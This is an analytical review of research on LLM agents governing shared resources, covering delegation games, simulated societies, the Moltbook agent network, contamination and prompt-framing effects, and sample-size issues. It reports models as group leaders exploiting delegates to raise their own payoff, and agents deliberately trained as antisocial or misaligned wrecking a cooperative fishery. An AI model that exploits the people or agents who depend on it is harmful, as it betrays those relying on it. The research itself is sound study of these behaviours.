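A vote also does little to help one mistreated member if the others are content. That member may do better by leaving, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

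### When the threat of leaving works

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies this kind of accountability with 30 agents that can join, leave or start groups. Each group has one leader, called a center, and the other members are its delegates. Agents join a group to split a fixed cost, much as farmers might share the cost of an office. There is no fish stock or other shared resource. The leader can exploit any delegate by taking part of its earnings.

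An agent on its own pays the whole cost, κ, every round. In a group of *m* members, including the leader, each pays κ/*m*. A delegate also loses ℓ by giving up control of its decisions. Joining a group with an honest leader is worthwhile if the saving is at least as large as this loss:

κ − κ/*m* ≥ ℓ, or *m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

The simulation sets κ at 1 and ℓ at 0.6, so *m* must be at least 2.5. The smallest attractive group therefore has three members.

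The upper limit depends on what a leader loses when a delegate goes. Membership stays fixed for a period of *L* rounds, during which the leader can take an amount *d* from a delegate every round. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. The leader's expected gain from exploiting one delegate for a whole period is

*d* × (1 + δ + … + δ^(*L*−1)) = *d* × (1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ).

The delegate then leaves, and the leader's share of the cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. If nobody ever takes the delegate's place, the leader's expected loss is

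δ^*L*/(1 − δ) × κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

The threat of leaving deters the leader if this loss is at least as large as the gain. (If an exploited delegate leaves only some of the time, the loss is multiplied by the probability that it leaves. In the simulation that probability is 1.)

With *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and *L* = 5, the gain is 1.96 and the loss is about 95.1/(*m*(*m* − 1)):

| Members | Honest group's benefit to each delegate per round | Leader's gain from exploiting one delegate | Leader's loss if nobody replaces it |
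|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

The loss exceeds the gain only in groups of seven or fewer, so groups of three to seven are both attractive to delegates and accountable. Larger groups save each delegate more money, but each delegate matters less to the leader. Dividing all 30 agents into groups of this size takes between five and ten groups.

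The upper limit depends on the rules. It drops from seven members to three if periods last 20 rounds instead of five, because the leader can exploit a delegate for longer before the delegate leaves. If an exploited delegate leaves only half the time, the limit is five.

### What the 30 agents did

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of 20 periods each with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, and told every agent to maximize its own total payoff. In five simulations, all 30 agents began in one group under a randomly chosen leader. In the other five, the agents began independently, and one volunteer became the first leader.

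| | One group at the start | Independent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven members | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' time under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

In 117 of the 200 periods, several groups of a suitable size existed at once, an arrangement called polycentric governance because authority has several independent centers. It arose in all ten simulations but never became stable. Groups grew, sometimes to 14 members, then lost delegates and formed again. The count of 117 depends only on group size, not on how leaders behaved, and agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of a suitable size.

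Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured gains relative to what agents would have earned alone, so a share above 100 percent means that delegates as a whole would have been better off staying independent. An exploited delegate loses 0.6 by giving up control and another 0.4 to its leader. Together these losses equal the whole cost of being alone, and the delegate still owes its share of the group's cost, so it is always worse off in that round than if it had not joined.

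Even honest leaders would have received a substantial share of the gains, because leaders do not pay the 0.6. Under these payoff rules, an honest leader gets 83 percent of the gains in a group of three and 36 percent in a group of seven. The leaders' share of 91.9 percent therefore looks less extreme for small groups than for large ones, and the rate of exploitation is clearer evidence of abuse than that share.

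The researchers also gave the same decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, without letting its answers affect the simulation. Both models volunteered to lead more than 96 percent of the time. But Sol began exploiting additional delegates in 41.8 percent of 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8 percent for Luna. When Luna did exploit delegates, it targeted 82 percent of those available, compared with 74 percent for Sol.

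Even in groups of three to seven, where the formula predicts that the threat of leaving will deter exploitation, Sol began exploiting delegates in 31 percent of decisions and Luna in 21 percent. Both did so more often in larger groups, as the formula predicts.

### Why leaving was a weak sanction

The rules forced exploited delegates to leave at the end of the period. This should have strongly deterred exploitation, but the formula assumes that nobody replaces them. In the simulation, other agents could join, and each time a former delegate chose a group, it had a 50 percent chance of seeing its old leader among the options again. The researchers added this chance of return so that permanent bans would not gradually break up the groups.

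Replacement limits what a leader loses by driving a delegate away. Suppose a leader of seven exploits one delegate, which leaves and is replaced a period later. The leader gains 1.96 from the exploitation and loses only about 0.11 through the higher cost. The loss would outweigh the gain only if the place stayed empty for about 200 rounds, twice the length of a simulation. Even in a group of three, it would have to stay empty for 14 rounds.

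The models' written explanations fit this account. In the 440 decisions where Sol exploited a delegate and Luna did not, Luna mostly discussed the higher costs it would face later, while Sol mostly discussed replacing the members who left. These explanations may not reflect what caused the decisions. Still, Sol's reasoning suited the game, since replacements were available and Sol had been instructed to maximize its own payoff. Its higher rate of exploitation could reflect a better understanding of the incentives as much as a greater willingness to do harm.

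Departing delegates also could not warn others, because the agents had no way to talk to each other. Agents could see how many members each group had, but only the leader and the exploited delegate knew about the exploitation. In a village, a family thinking of joining would probably have heard about it. A natural next test would be to add a public record of how leaders treated their delegates, which could make replacements harder to find. If delegates could talk, they could also agree to leave together, which would hurt a leader far more than losing them one at a time.

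Some evidence from human groups supports the effect of monitoring on group size. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chávez and others with members of Chilean fisheries. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often all joined a single group. Without monitoring, they formed more groups, which were much smaller.

### Several centers are not yet nested layers

Ostrom's eighth principle, nested organization, calls for smaller groups to belong to larger ones. The Philippine irrigation associations, for example, need their federation to look after the dam they share. An association cannot maintain the dam by competing with its neighbors for members.

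The groups in *The Delegation Dilemma* are polycentric but not nested. Each agent belongs to exactly one group, the groups share no resource such as a dam or fish stock, and no higher body can settle a dispute between them or stop a leader from exploiting its delegates. Having five groups gives an unhappy delegate more places to go, but each leader still has complete authority within its own group.

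A federation can have both features, with several independent groups at one level and a shared council above them. To test the eighth principle, a simulation would need a problem that crosses group boundaries, such as several villages fishing in connected lakes. The villages would set their own catch limits, while a council of their representatives decided how many fish had to reach the next lake. The council would raise the problem of accountability again, because the villages would need a way to remove representatives who favored their own lake.

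## Open-ended simulated societies and live agent networks

The experiments described so far gave agents a defined problem, such as sharing a lake or choosing a leader. Other researchers have built simulated societies in which agents can farm, trade, fight or explore, and in 2026 several teams began studying Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. The designers of the simulated societies wrote most of the institutions themselves, and the clearest sign of self-governance on Moltbook is that agents sometimes complain about spam, although both settings seem to leave more room for unplanned institutions than a defined problem does.

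### Nine agents and a sovereign

Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant conflict until they submitted to a ruler. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same would happen among nine agents running GPT-3.5. Each agent starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eats 1 unit of food a day. It can farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. An agent being robbed can concede or resist, and if it resists, the stronger side is more likely to win.

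Conceding is permanent. The robber becomes the superior of the agent that conceded, may take any of its food or land, and is supposed to protect it from others. If the superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates come under that agent too.

In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, including some with altered settings, behavior changed sharply once that happened:

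| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery attempts that the target resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The rules strongly favor all nine agents ending up under one ruler. Only an agent without a superior can concede, and no agent can leave its superior, so the number of independent agents can fall but never rise. Eight concessions are enough to leave only one independent agent, who rules the rest.

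Hunger did not force the agents to fight. A farmer's harvest equals its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produce 5 units of food on average, five times what an agent needs. The prompts gave the agents other reasons to rob: they described the agents as self-centered, ranked glory above self-preservation, and stated that robbery could raise an agent's social position while farming could not.

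The prompts also instructed agents to submit only after losing many times to the same robber. Agents that forget their defeats can't follow this instruction, which may be why groups with a one-day memory took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, compared with 21 days in a baseline run.

Some of the peace also followed from the rules, because subordinates could not rob their superior or resist it. The superior was prompted to protect subordinates and punish those who robbed them, but the list of available actions did not include punishment.

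The researchers therefore gave the agents the option to submit and set the consequences of doing so. The agents decided when to submit and to whom, but they could not replace the ruler or limit its power. This ruler is more like the king in SovSim than like the officials Valencia's farmers elect.

### A tax law in Minecraft

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) placed agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. In one experiment, 25 agents lived under a written constitution that required them to put 20 percent of their possessions in a community chest whenever taxes were due. Three other agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes, and another managed a vote on amendments. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and any amendments took effect halfway through.

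Before the vote, the agents paid about 20 percent in tax. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the group lowered the tax rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and payments fell to 9 percent. Pro-tax campaigners had the opposite effect. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed about the same despite the campaigning, so the agents were responding to the change in the law and not just to the campaigners. Each version of the experiment had four runs.

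This is collective choice, but a narrow form of it. The citizens commented on the law and voted on amendments, but the election manager drafted the amendments, and the citizens could not change the voting procedure. The document was called a constitution, but the tax rate it set is an operational rule in Ostrom's terms. The new rate may not have been the citizens' idea, since the sample instructions for an anti-tax campaigner recommended a rate of 5 to 10 percent.

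It is hard to tell why the agents complied with the tax law. Ahn and colleagues left out guards and police to keep the experiment simple, so nobody punished tax evasion. But the program also signaled the agents when taxes were due and gave them the text of the law, so they may have paid because they were following an instruction. The closest thing to an unplanned institution was an agent with the job of guard choosing to watch over the chests in several runs.

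Both simulations used models that are now old. Later simulations, including *Law in Silico* and *Democracy-in-Silico*, had more detailed political systems, but the researchers still supplied the legislatures. Others are much larger, though size alone does not give agents more control over their rules. *AgentSociety* (2025), which Dai and colleagues cite, has more than ten thousand agents and models subjects such as polarization and universal basic income.

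### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that works much like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents publish posts, comment, vote posts up or down, and form communities called submolts. Their human creators can only watch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that operates an agent on its owner's computer. After the owner registers the agent, it regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries out the steps.

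Estimates of the site's size depend on what researchers count. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12 percent of which were active during one study. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It found that activity was spread very unevenly and that attention to posts faded over time, as on human sites. These patterns can arise without any shared rules, so they are weak evidence about governance.

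In March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join its Superintelligence Labs (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). It was unclear at the time whether the site would stay open (Curry, 2026, *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands*). The paper by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, revised in October, covers about three times as many posts as a dataset that ended the day before the announcement. This suggests that agents kept posting after the sale, although the two teams may have collected posts differently. The studies of norms described below use data from before the sale.

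### Complaints and warnings

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents from January 27 to February 28, 2026, using a dataset of about 1 million posts and 3.2 million comments. To look for norms, they took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts and used software to group similar posts. They then used a language model to check ten typical posts from each group for a clear norm. It found one in 406 of the 861 groups, and 130 communities had at least one such group.

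A repeated format is weak evidence of a norm in Ostrom's sense, because it doesn't show that anyone expects others to use the format. Many of the groups consisted of nearly identical messages for creating and trading a digital token called mbc-20. These messages made up 57 percent of all posts on the site. The language model classified them as following a norm, while agents in other communities complained that they were spam.

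Those complaints are better evidence. Feng and colleagues found token messages in 47 of the 160 communities they identified as not being about cryptocurrency. They also collected 886 distinct posts in which agents discussed the tokens in ordinary language. They classified 217 as strong complaints, meaning direct objections, 581 as neutral, and 88 as soft complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a data format).

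Complaints therefore made up 34 percent of these discussions but only about 0.03 percent of all posts. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 47 communities that had received token messages. Agents also complained in 30 communities that had received none, which Feng and colleagues interpret as enforcement across community boundaries. But those agents may only have been reacting to what they saw elsewhere on the site. The study did not measure whether the token posters changed their behavior, and they may never have seen the complaints.

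Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents responded to potentially risky instructions. Their sample had 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They labeled a post "action-inducing" if it contained words such as "use", "run", "should" or "steps", and 18.4 percent of posts met this definition. They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it included warnings such as "unsafe", "risky" or "against rules". These warnings were more common in replies to action-inducing posts than in replies to other posts, and hostile replies were rare for both kinds of post.

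Word lists are a crude way to measure this. A post recommending a book could count as action-inducing, and a comment about a risky investment as norm enforcement. Posts about running software may also attract talk of security risks whether or not anyone is correcting the author. Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but they present no statistical test and show the rates only in a chart. The result justifies a closer look, preferably with people reading a sample of the replies.

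### Do the agents respond to one another?

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, asked whether Moltbook works as a social network or only looks like one. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from more than 120,000 agents over 40 days, and compared the agents' behavior with published figures for people:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human sites |
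|---|---|---|
| Interactions that the other party returned | 3.3% | 22% to 60% |
| Authors who commented on their own posts' threads | 8.6% | 30% to 40% on Reddit |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10% to 20% on Reddit |

The comparisons are rough, since the 22 percent figure, for example, comes from people following each other on Twitter rather than replying to each other. But the gaps are large, and Feng and colleagues found a similarly low rate of returned interactions, 2.9 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a language model trained on human debates to compare comments with what they replied to. The model classified 65 percent of cases as having no argumentative connection and only 0.01 percent as outright disagreement.

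They found no evidence that agents enforced community norms, which seems to contradict the other two studies. The results probably differ because the teams examined different data. Feng and colleagues searched for objections to one kind of spam and found a few hundred, which would barely show up in an analysis of millions of votes and replies. Some agents object to what others post, but too rarely to have much effect on the site as a whole.

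Votes did not discourage bad behavior either. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified the ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material, according to their automated labels. Together, these accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Agents also had little reason to care about their reputations. More than 90 percent of those that had posted or commented at least five times had stopped at least two days before the study ended. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents kept no memory between sessions. The villagers Ostrom studied, by contrast, expected to live beside the same neighbors for decades, so a scolding or a small fine could affect how people treated them for years.

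### Owners, shared instructions and platform rules

It is also hard to know who is responsible for what an agent posts, because a human owner sets up each agent and can tell it what to write. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), cited by Feng and colleagues, used the timing of posts to separate human influence from independent activity. Li found that people had started many of the episodes that went viral.

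Some accounts may not be language-model agents. The most active account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which suggests a simple script. Ruan also mentions a data breach that exposed 1.5 million of the agents' access tokens. Anyone who obtained a working token could have posted under that agent's name.

Shared instructions are a bigger problem for claims about norms. Moltbook agents download the same instruction files from the site, so thousands of them can behave alike without having influenced one another. Every example post in these files used a community called "general", and 63 percent of all posts went there. The files also encouraged agents to correct mistaken posts, so an agent that warned others about a risky instruction might have been following Moltbook's advice rather than a norm the agents had developed.

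Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the files. They concluded that hard constraints change behavior while soft guidance does not, but their figures are less clear than that:

| Change | What happened next | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new agents, including 3 posts in the first 24 hours | Actions on the first day fell by 88% | New agents still averaged 3.57 posts, more than the limit |
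| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in "general" | Such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | Their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| New checklist telling agents not to post just because time has passed | Posts across the site fell by 48% | Only four days of data, and several instructions changed at once |

Based on the shares in the second row, other posts in "general" also fell by about 79 percent, so the ban probably explains little of the drop. A large decline followed the third change, even though the instruction not to post was only guidance. Including an instruction in the checklist that agents carry out may matter more than the platform's ability to enforce it.

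The platform imposed these changes and the agents had no vote, though someone who saw only the posts could mistake any of the changes for a new norm. Ruan reached a similar conclusion about OpenClaw and the services around it, using the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a society needs to last. Ruan checked for 64 functions, such as settling disputes and passing on values, and found at most 19 percent of them. Even those existed mostly as technical infrastructure, with almost no active governance.

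### What is missing by Ostrom's standard

None of these settings has a shared resource like the GovSim lake. In *Artificial Leviathan*, each agent farms its own land, and the land never wears out. The tax experiment created a common chest, but the agents' main decision was how much to put in.

Attention is the nearest equivalent to a shared resource on Moltbook, because each post takes up space in the feed and leaves less for others. In early February, as the number of posts grew rapidly, the share that received any comment fell from 90 to 32 percent. Spam can therefore overload the agents' capacity to read and respond. But that capacity returns as soon as the spam stops, whereas an overfished lake may never recover. Agents also don't need comments to survive, so they have less reason to protect the feed than a village has to protect its pasture.

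Moltbook's agents have few ways to impose consequences or change the rules. They can downvote a post to lower its score, but they rarely do. They can create communities, but they can't vote to limit how often everyone posts or to rewrite the checklist. Agents in the tax experiment could amend the law, but nobody penalized those who broke it.

Complaints could still be the first step toward graduated sanctions. In the GovSim fishery, asking a greedy agent for an explanation was sometimes enough to restrain it. A complaint works best as a sanction when the offender knows that something worse may follow. On Moltbook, responses to hostility usually did not escalate. Feng and colleagues found that most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies were neutral.

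Researchers could test for escalation with existing data. They could follow accounts that kept posting token messages in the same community and check whether the complaints grew sharper and downvotes followed. They could also check whether accounts that received complaints later posted less than similar accounts that received none. If they did, even without a further penalty, that would be the first good evidence that verbal correction works on a live agent network.

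## Did the agents create the institutions, or did the set-up

On Moltbook, human owners and shared instruction files can produce behavior that looks like a norm. Closed simulations have no owners, but a catch limit or a fine can still come from outside the group, either from the model's training text or from an experimenter who suggested it through a menu of actions or a phrase in the prompt. Five copies of the same model may also behave alike without any rule. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, though often in games other than the fishery.

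### Textbook solutions

Piatti and colleagues based the GovSim fishery on published research into the norms of fishing communities. The models' training text very likely included that research, along with the work of Hardin and Ostrom, so a group that agrees on quotas could be repeating a known solution. Researchers call this problem data contamination.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned an experiment on conventions in which agents met in random pairs, each chose a name, and both earned points if the names matched. Whole populations settled on one name. Barrie and Törnberg asked 14 models whether the game's instructions resembled any known theory. Most recognized a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match was to choose the same name again, though fewer could predict how the whole population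 would behave. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that nobody could tell whether the agents had worked out a convention or reproduced one from their training data. They doubted that disguising the game would help, and suggested inventing one that no model could have read about.

The experimenters argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) that an agent that recognizes the game still can't tell from that which name will win. The models also assumed they were playing a single partner, and sticking to the name that worked with that partner would have slowed agreement across the population. Small, stubborn minorities could overturn an established name, which is hard to explain if the agents were following a memorized script.

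This defense is weaker for a fishery. The naming game has many equally good answers, but the best catch from a full GovSim lake is always 50 units. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because a game with a known best strategy is more exposed to contamination. Fishery researchers could use the same defense if they studied choices with no textbook answer, such as which agent inspects the catches first.

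Models recognize most commons experiments when asked. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose September 2026 version covers 576 social simulations, gave the instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the purpose. They succeeded in 65 percent of cases overall and in 91 percent of those involving public goods or common-pool resources.

Recognition can also change behavior. In one simulation that the auditors repeated, agents saw a full list of who was friends with whom, and 61 percent of the resulting groups of three matched a well-known theory of social balance. Some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the friendships from conversation, the figure fell to 34 percent.

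However, a model won't necessarily use a solution that appears in its training data. The early GovSim models were presumably trained on text about Hardin too, and most of them still overfished the lake until the stock collapsed. A better test changes the game so that the familiar answer is wrong. Gupta and colleagues hid the equations, which makes a numerical answer harder to copy, but the general advice to fish less still applies.

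In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the payoffs in economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version it gave the responder 40 points, so a responder should have refused anything less. Only one of 12 models used 40 as its cutoff. Another accepted offers of 33 and 37 and refused those of 30 or less, which is roughly people's cutoff in the ordinary game. In a separate test, three of ten models defected in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma even though the altered payoffs gave them no reason to. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones might follow the payoffs better.

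Teo found a related pattern in a public goods game. Agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but did not contribute less when told a round was the last. They seemed to respond to the type of game rather than their position in it.

A commons version of this test could use fish that triple each month instead of doubling. The group could then catch up to two-thirds of the fish each month, because the remaining third would triple back to the original number. Agents that still agreed to take half would probably be repeating a familiar answer. The deliberating groups in *Internal vs. External* adapted when contributing became harmful, which is some of the best evidence so far that agents can fit their rules to unfamiliar conditions. However, they scored only slightly better than groups with no rules.

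### Suggestions from the interface

Rehm's law interface lists membership and a penalty rate among the things a law can change, so agents did not have to think of exile or fines themselves. They often proposed exile, whereas agents in the original GovSim conversations rarely mentioned punishment. The comparison is rough because Rehm's agents ran on newer models and often faced starvation, but the interface probably accounts for some of the difference.

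In *Project Sid*, the prompt described the election manager as "essentially a legislator" and called for amendments about as long as the existing laws. The legislator, the numbered list of amendments and the vote therefore came from the prompt.

Even a number in a box can influence a catch. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play a single round of a common-pool game in which each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens. The group does best at about 11.5 tokens each, while self-interested players would take about 18.4. The researchers filled in a number in advance and measured its pull:

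pull = probability of choosing the number when it is filled in − probability of choosing it otherwise.

Averaged across the models, the pull was positive for all six numbers tested, including 26, which a player would have no reason to choose out of self-interest or for the group's benefit. The pull was generally weaker when the prompt included the phrase "select whatever number you prefer" and stronger when it presented the number as the system's suggestion. Each model made one decision, with no chance to learn from the result. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite a study of people in which the effect of a default faded over repeated rounds after the experimenters removed the default.

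The interface can explain where agents got the idea of a penalty, but not whether a group adopts it or uses it well. Bin Tareaf offered punishment in a public goods game with the same payoffs as Teo's, and agents bought it in 97 percent of runs for the median model. Two models never bought any. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that could be compared. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents also had the option to punish but mostly preferred rewards, and Rehm's groups voted down nearly every exile law that named the agents to be exiled.

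### Wording

One short note reversed how most of Rehm's agents voted on their own removal. Bin Tareaf tested how common such effects are. Changes in content, such as giving an agent a selfish personality or asking it to reason step by step, significantly altered behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes in presentation, such as reordering the options or switching a description between a sentence and a table, did so in 8 of 71.

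Most changes in presentation had little effect, but some had large ones. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points, an effect that experimenters can detect only by testing both orders.

Statements that seem neutral can matter too. In 11 of 12 comparisons in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, GovSim groups whose prompts described all relationships as neutral scored lower than groups whose prompts did not mention relationships. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. Higher returns on contributions generally increased cooperation in both languages, so the agents were not responding to wording alone.

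Some results do hold when the scenario is reworded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their sanctioning game as a community project with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group, and the agents' main behavior did not change significantly. Neutral labels also made little difference to how the kings in SovSim behaved.

People are also sensitive to wording. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) describes an experiment in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) found that the effect of punishment in human public goods experiments depended on several features of the design, including whether players had to put money into the common fund or could withdraw money that started there. Sensitivity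 to wording does not rule out self-governance, but a result from a single prompt is weak evidence for it.

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, simulated farmers who irrigate fields and catch fish in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. They found that changing the payoffs influenced behavior more than describing the farmers as altruistic or rational. But they changed the payoffs in a version where a conventional algorithm calculated the farmers' strategies, so the finding does not show that language-model agents respond more to incentives than to wording.

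### Copies that agree

Most GovSim groups consist of copies of one model, and these copies may behave alike without any rule. Copies of GPT-4-turbo, for example, settled on 10 units each before any of them had proposed a limit.

*Theory of Scene* goes further by preventing its GovSim agents, which all ran the same Qwen model, from communicating. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the resource lasted an average of 3.2 months out of 12 across the three scenarios. The researchers then added a template that had each agent consider whether the group was competing for the resource and, if so, how to divide it. Average survival rose to 10.2 months. Agents that could not see one another's past catches did about as well, so the improvement required the researchers' template but no monitoring, promises or penalties.

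Being alike doesn't help agents when they need to do different things. *Theory of Scene* also put 100 agents on a resource of 100 units, where the sustainable share is half a unit each. Agents can only take whole units, so the resource lasts only if half of them take one unit and the other half take nothing. Real fishers might take turns, but identical agents have no obvious way to decide who goes first. A group that managed to take turns would therefore be much better evidence of a rule than five agents that all take 10 units.

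A rule should also help a group deal with someone who breaks it. *Social Priors* (2026) started with a GovSim fishery in which five copies of a reference model talked to one another and survived all 12 months in every run. The researchers then replaced one member with a version trained to be antisocial or misaligned:

| Replacement's training | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months survived |
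|---|---|---|
| Antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Antisocial, with stated intent | 0 of 15 | 2.9 |
| Misaligned | 5 of 15 | 6.8 |

The original groups' success therefore did not depend on an arrangement that could control a determined offender. This was a hard test because there were no fines. GPT-4o residents did restrain a greedy newcomer in the original GovSim study, but that newcomer also ran on GPT-4o and was open to persuasion.

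Cooperation can also depend on how similar agents believe they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), telling models how similar the other player was could lead them to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which agents cooperated with others running the same model but abandoned their cooperative norms after meeting agents that ran different models.

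Larger groups make restraint harder. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies as computer code and tested the strategies in groups of 4 to 256. They prompted the models for both selfish strategies and ones that served the group. When simulated users copied whoever earned the most, selfish strategies took over in larger groups and total earnings fell. These agents could not talk or punish, so the experiment shows what an institution would have to overcome but does not test whether one could.

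Similarity among agents is not a complete explanation either, because groups of identical GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake. The villagers Ostrom studied often had similar interests too. Similarity and a shared rule are hard to tell apart because they predict the same behavior until something goes wrong.

### Five runs of 12 months

Suppose that three of five runs survive. The natural estimate of the survival rate is 60 percent, but very different true rates could easily produce the same result. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that at least three of five runs survive is

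10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This is about 2.5 percent when *p* is 0.147. At the other end, the chance that no more than three survive is about 2.5 percent when *p* is 0.947. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 15 to 95 percent:

| Runs that survive | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
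| 18 of 30 | 60% | 41% to 77% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

Even five successes out of five are compatible with a group that fails about half the time. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, and the SovSim runs, for example, were not. In *Relational Priors*, positive attitudes between agents raised the GovSim score for one model by 24.7 points compared with negative ones, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 63.4.

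Consistent results across many models can partly make up for having few runs of each. Some studies have more runs, such as *Theory of Scene*, with 50 per scenario, and Bin Tareaf, with 30 for most models in the repeated games.

Doing more runs does not make up for each run being short. A group with a 1 percent chance of collapse each month has an 89 percent chance of surviving a year (0.99¹²), so it would look quite stable in a 12-month game, but it has only a 30 percent chance of surviving ten years (0.99¹²⁰).

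*Theory of Scene* extended GovSim to 120 months. The fishery lasted until the agents deliberately used it up near the end, but half the pasture runs had ended by month 12 and half the river runs by month 28. The agents would take a sustainable amount for months, then divide up the whole resource instead of the sustainable half and destroy it in a single round. They had no second check to catch the mistake.

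Short experiments can show that agents are able to write a rule or punish an offender, but not that their institutions will last, which is what Ostrom wanted to explain. The commons she studied outlived their founders, whereas most simulated groups end with the members they started with. Shi and colleagues ran their simulation for 100 simulated years, so longer simulations are feasible, but they would also need births, departures and newcomers who have to learn the rules.

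### What a convincing demonstration would need

Flint Ashery and colleagues use a strict definition of emergence, in which a group-wide pattern arises from local interactions without any central institution. On that definition, GovSim already gives the agents too much help by publicly reporting every catch. An experiment meant to show spontaneous governance would have to turn off these reports, or at least make agents give something up to learn what the others caught.

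It would also need a control group without the supplied interface. Rehm's comparison of groups with and without laws measures how much lawmaking helps them survive. To find out whether agents invent institutions, researchers would have to look for rules, inspections and penalties in the groups that had no law interface. Talk alone may be too limited, because nobody can collect a fine with words, so a third group should have general tools that do not mention governance:

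| Group | What agents can do besides fishing | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Talk only | Talk | Whether agents form and keep agreements without help |
| General tools | Talk, give fish away, pay to see a catch, write in a shared notebook | Whether agents turn ordinary actions into monitoring and fines |
| Law interface | Talk, propose laws and vote | How much a ready-made legislature adds |
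| Law interface with a pointless option | The same, plus a setting that affects nothing | Whether agents legislate about whatever the menu lists |

If agents in the second group paid one member to inspect catches and made offenders hand over fish, they would have created a monitor and a fine that their available actions did not suggest. Laws passed by the fourth group would be weaker evidence that the agents created their own institutions if many of those laws concerned the pointless setting.

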